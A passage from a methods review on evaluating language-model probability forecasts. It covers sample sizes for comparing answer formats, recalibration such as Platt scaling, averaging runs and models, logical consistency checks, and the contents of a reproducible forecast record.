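Adding a third timing version would fill the largest gap in the research on running updates. The model receives the evidence in pieces and gives an estimate after each, but the experimenter replaces every earlier estimate in the conversation with "Noted." Comparing this version with ordinary running updates shows how seeing past estimates affects the model's answers, while comparing it with the single final estimate shows the effect of delivering the evidence in pieces. When the model reasons, the experimenter also has to decide whether its earlier reasoning stays visible, and make the same choice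 for both versions with running updates.

### How many questions it takes

Every format should answer the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others and pairing removes that variation. The researcher subtracts one format's Brier score from the other's on each question and averages the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of questions needed to detect an average difference of d is

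n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s = 0.15 and d = 0.01, which is about how much step-by-step reasoning seemed to improve event forecasts, n is about 1,760. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about twice that n, because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each with its own noise.

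Without pairing, the experiment would need many more questions. In one study, Schoenegger and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.17 for the Brier scores themselves. With a standard deviation of 0.17, testing two formats on separate sets of questions would require about 4,500 questions per format.

Published studies are mostly smaller. With s = 0.15 and one model, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is:

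| Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 1,760 | 0.010 |

Schoenegger and colleagues compared prompts on 100 questions, and the human comparison in *ForecastBench* (2024) used 200. Adding models helps less than adding questions, because all the models face the same outcomes. Larger counts can be misleading. One of Alur and colleagues' benchmarks has 1,610 questions, but these are 322 questions asked on five dates each. If the five differences for each question were almost identical, the smallest difference the benchmark could detect would be 0.023 rather than 0.010.

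Authors can also underestimate how many questions they need. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which examined whether AI forecasting errors spread to people, reports that its 179 questions gave only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed. It suggests that about 500 questions would have raised the chance to 80%. But the correct number is about 1,300, because the required number of questions grows with the square of the ratio between the smallest detectable effect (0.063) and the observed effect (0.023).

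Running each question several times reduces the number of questions needed, up to a point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula that accounts for repeated runs. Suppose random variation between runs contributes 0.0100 of the variance of 0.0225 (0.15²), and lasting differences between questions contribute the rest. Averaging the scores of ten runs per question cuts the first part to 0.0010 and the required number of questions to about 1,060. With unlimited runs, the required number would still be 980.

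Showing that a format changes forecasts is much easier than showing that it makes them more accurate, and doesn't require knowing the outcomes. If the difference between two formats' forecasts for the same question has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across questions, 32 questions are enough to detect an average shift of five points. Detecting a change in accuracy takes more questions because each outcome provides little information. Moving a forecast from 60% to 70% lowers the squared error by 0.07 if the event happens and raises it by 0.13 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is zero for an event with a 65% chance.

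### Recalibration in log-odds

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can keep the format and correct its numbers. The usual correction, called Platt scaling, works in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 89% (odds of 4^1.5 = 8). An a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which suits a model that is too cautious, and an a between 0 and 1 moves them towards 50%. The constant b shifts all forecasts in the same direction. For example, b = 0.5 turns 50% into 62%.

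This correction never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can repair calibration but not discrimination. It also makes some forecasts worse. If the model gives 40% to an event that then happens, a = 1.5 lowers the forecast to 35% and raises the squared error from 0.36 to 0.42.

The AIA Forecaster combines such a correction with averaging. Ten copies of a model search for news and forecast independently. A supervisor, also a language model, then looks for disagreements between them, runs searches to resolve these, and replaces the average only if it is highly confident in its revision. Last, the system scales the forecast with a = √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. Alur and colleagues tested the parts on 498 questions from ForecastBench:

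| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Scaled, factor fitted on another dataset | 0.1104 |
| Scaled, factor of √3 | 0.1076 |

Scaling brought a larger gain than averaging. The full system scored 0.1076, and the paper reports the same score for scaling the plain average, so it is unclear what the supervisor adds after scaling. Superforecasters scored 0.1110, which was not significantly different from the full system's score. A simpler supervisor, which read the ten forecasts and wrote its own forecast without searching, did worse than the plain average (0.1168) because it gave too much weight to outliers.

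### Corrections that do not transfer

Alur and colleagues scaled forecasts away from 50% because they found language models too cautious. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same factor of √3 to single forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The cause is uncertain because the two systems used different models, prompts and questions, but a plausible one is that the earlier system averaged several forecasts. An average of forecasts that draw on different evidence tends to be too close to 50%, so it needs more scaling than a single forecast.

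In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found overconfidence instead, and its size depended on the format. When Llama 3.3 70B stated a probability, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.119. When it wrote a rationale and chose "Yes" or "No", and the researchers read the token probabilities, the ECE was 0.265. In both formats, the model ranked an event that happened above one that did not in about 66% of pairs. The two formats therefore separated events about equally well but needed different amounts of correction.

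A correction fitted to one format can make forecasts less accurate in another. Suppose that events a model puts at 80% without reasoning happen 89% of the time, so a = 1.5 is the right correction. After reasoning, events the same model puts at 95% happen 85% of the time. Applying a = 1.5 to the forecasts made after reasoning raises the 95% to 98.8%, which increases the gap from 10 to almost 14 points. The right factor for these forecasts is about 0.6.

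Dai and colleagues designed a more flexible correction, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model with one billion parameters reads the question and another model's forecast, then produces a distribution over possible probabilities. This distribution is built from Beta distributions, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. Its mean is the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points. Both fit a single yes-or-no outcome equally well, so the researchers also trained the calibrator on the spread of human forecasts for the same question, or on how much its market price moved.

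They tested it on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved after the models' training data ended. The first two columns below show results for Claude Sonnet 4 on those questions. The other columns show results for Qwen3 32B on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that the training data did not include.

| | Claude, Brier score | Claude, ECE | Qwen on Kalshi, Brier score | Qwen on Kalshi, ECE |
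|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling worked almost as well as the calibrator on familiar platforms but made the forecasts worse on Kalshi, where the calibrator still helped. (This version of Platt scaling starts from the probability rather than its log-odds.) However, given only the question and no forecast to correct, the calibrator scored 0.140, better than Claude's stated forecasts. If two formats were compared after this correction, both sets of forecasts would therefore partly reflect the calibrator's own predictions.

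Any correction is less reliable for risk estimates, because analysts have to fit it on ordinary events. With a = 1.5, a stated risk of 0.1% becomes about 1 in 32,000, yet the data used to fit a may contain hardly any forecasts below 5%. In a risk model with several steps, the result also depends on whether the analyst corrects each step or only the total. For example, five steps at 80% each give a total of 33%, which becomes 55% if the analyst corrects every step and 25% if they correct only the total.

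### Averaging over runs, orders and formats

Forecasts can be averaged without knowing the outcomes, but averaging reduces only the errors that differ between estimates. If each run has a random error with a standard deviation of ten points and all runs share a bias of five points, the typical error is 11.2 points for one run and 5.9 for the average of ten, and averaging more runs cannot bring it below five.

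Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how large the errors that persist across runs can be. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts improved the Brier score by 6.6%. The researchers also asked for the probability that each event would not happen (its complement), and for the probabilities of sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. The probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 100%, as should those in each set. Averaging cut the squared error in the sum by 76% for complements but by only 21% for the sets. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the random part of the squared error, so roughly 85% of the error was random for complements and a quarter for the sets. More runs would barely reduce the non-random error.

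Sometimes there is little randomness to remove. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B five times for each probability of a stock price movement, and 95% of the answers were the same every time.

Averaging over evidence orders removes an order effect only if the errors in the two orders cancel. In the belief-adjustment model described earlier, a person with full sensitivity ends at 32% or 68% depending on the order, and the average is the correct 50%. If the person is only half as sensitive to positive evidence, the two orders give 26% and 44%. Their average is 35%, because both are biased towards negative evidence.

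The result of averaging over formats also depends on the scale used. The public's median estimates of extinction risk in two formats were 5% and 1 in 15 million. Their plain average is 2.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 17,000. Neither method can determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

Past outcomes can help choose the weights for combining forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined pairs of language models on ForecastBench. The plain average beat both models in 66% of 1,121 pairs, and combinations with weights learned from outcomes did so in 96%. The learned weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. The researchers split the data at random, so related questions could fall on both sides of the split, which may make the learned weights look better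 than they are. Combining more than three models added little. Nobody appears to have run the same test with several formats of one model.

Even good weights don't remove a bias that all the formats share. For example, most of the simulated experts would probably have misread the ambiguous question about ransoms in any answer format.

### Consistency checks without outcomes

Corrections and learned weights need outcomes, but logical checks do not. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten of them. One requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to sum to one. Another requires two wordings of a question to get the same answer. A third suits attacks with several steps:

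P(break in) × P(steal files, given a break-in) = P(both)

If a model gives a 50% chance to event A, 60% to event B given A, and 40% to both happening, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because the first two imply a 30% chance of both. Paleka and colleagues measure contradictions like this by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They counted a check as failed if the contradiction was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its complement. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of complement checks and 41% of conditional checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

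Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent within each format and between formats, for example by asking for the probability of an event in percent and of its complement in odds. The result depends on whether the questions share a prompt. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about 14 related events in separate prompts and found contradictions, which almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one prompt. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user felt optimistic, made the contradictions worse.

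Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that always answers 50% passes the complement check, and one that is certain of a single wrong outcome passes every check. Across 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found that the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also found this link, but it varied with the check and the set of questions. On platform questions, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for the complement check. On questions written from news articles, the correlation for the complement check was −0.36.

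Training can improve accuracy while making one kind of consistency worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced most contradictions but increased those between its forecasts for events and their complements by 46%. Dai and colleagues tested the same trained model and measured a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.185 for the original.

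A failed check also doesn't show which number to change. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these forecasts consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

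Their experiments show that accuracy depends on how the contradictions are removed. Changing the forecasts just enough to remove every contradiction improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4.0% worse. A small model they trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so the reasoning seems to contain information about which forecast to trust.

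### What a record must contain

A reviewer who receives only "89%" can't check any of this. The record has to include the model's original answers and every step between them and the reported number. Here is an invented example:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Full wording, deadline and the rule for deciding the outcome |
| Evidence | Saved text of six reports, in the order shown, with the date of each |
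| Prompt | Every message, including system instructions, the answer format and any earlier estimates left visible |
| Model | Exact version, provider and date of use |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and random seeds |
| Outputs | Full text of ten answers from 70% to 90%, plus one failed request and its retry |
| Calculation | Plain average of 80%, then a = 1.5 and b = 0, fitted on 600 earlier forecasts in this format |
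| Reported estimate | 89% |

Links alone don't preserve the evidence, because web pages change. Users may also be unable to control some settings. Andrews and Sarkar list the provider and settings for each of their models, and note that the services they used for Claude and GPT-5.6 did not let them set a temperature. They also report 4,744 retries among 345,500 requests to GPT-OSS-120B and give the reasons for them.

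With this record, a reviewer can recalculate the 89% exactly and see how it would change with a different average or correction. The reviewer may not be able to run the model again, because a provider may withdraw the model or a search service it uses. Paleka and colleagues could not test an earlier forecasting system because it depended on a news service that was no longer available. If the model is still available, new runs will probably not match the old ones word for word, so the reviewer should compare the new average with the spread of the ten saved answers.
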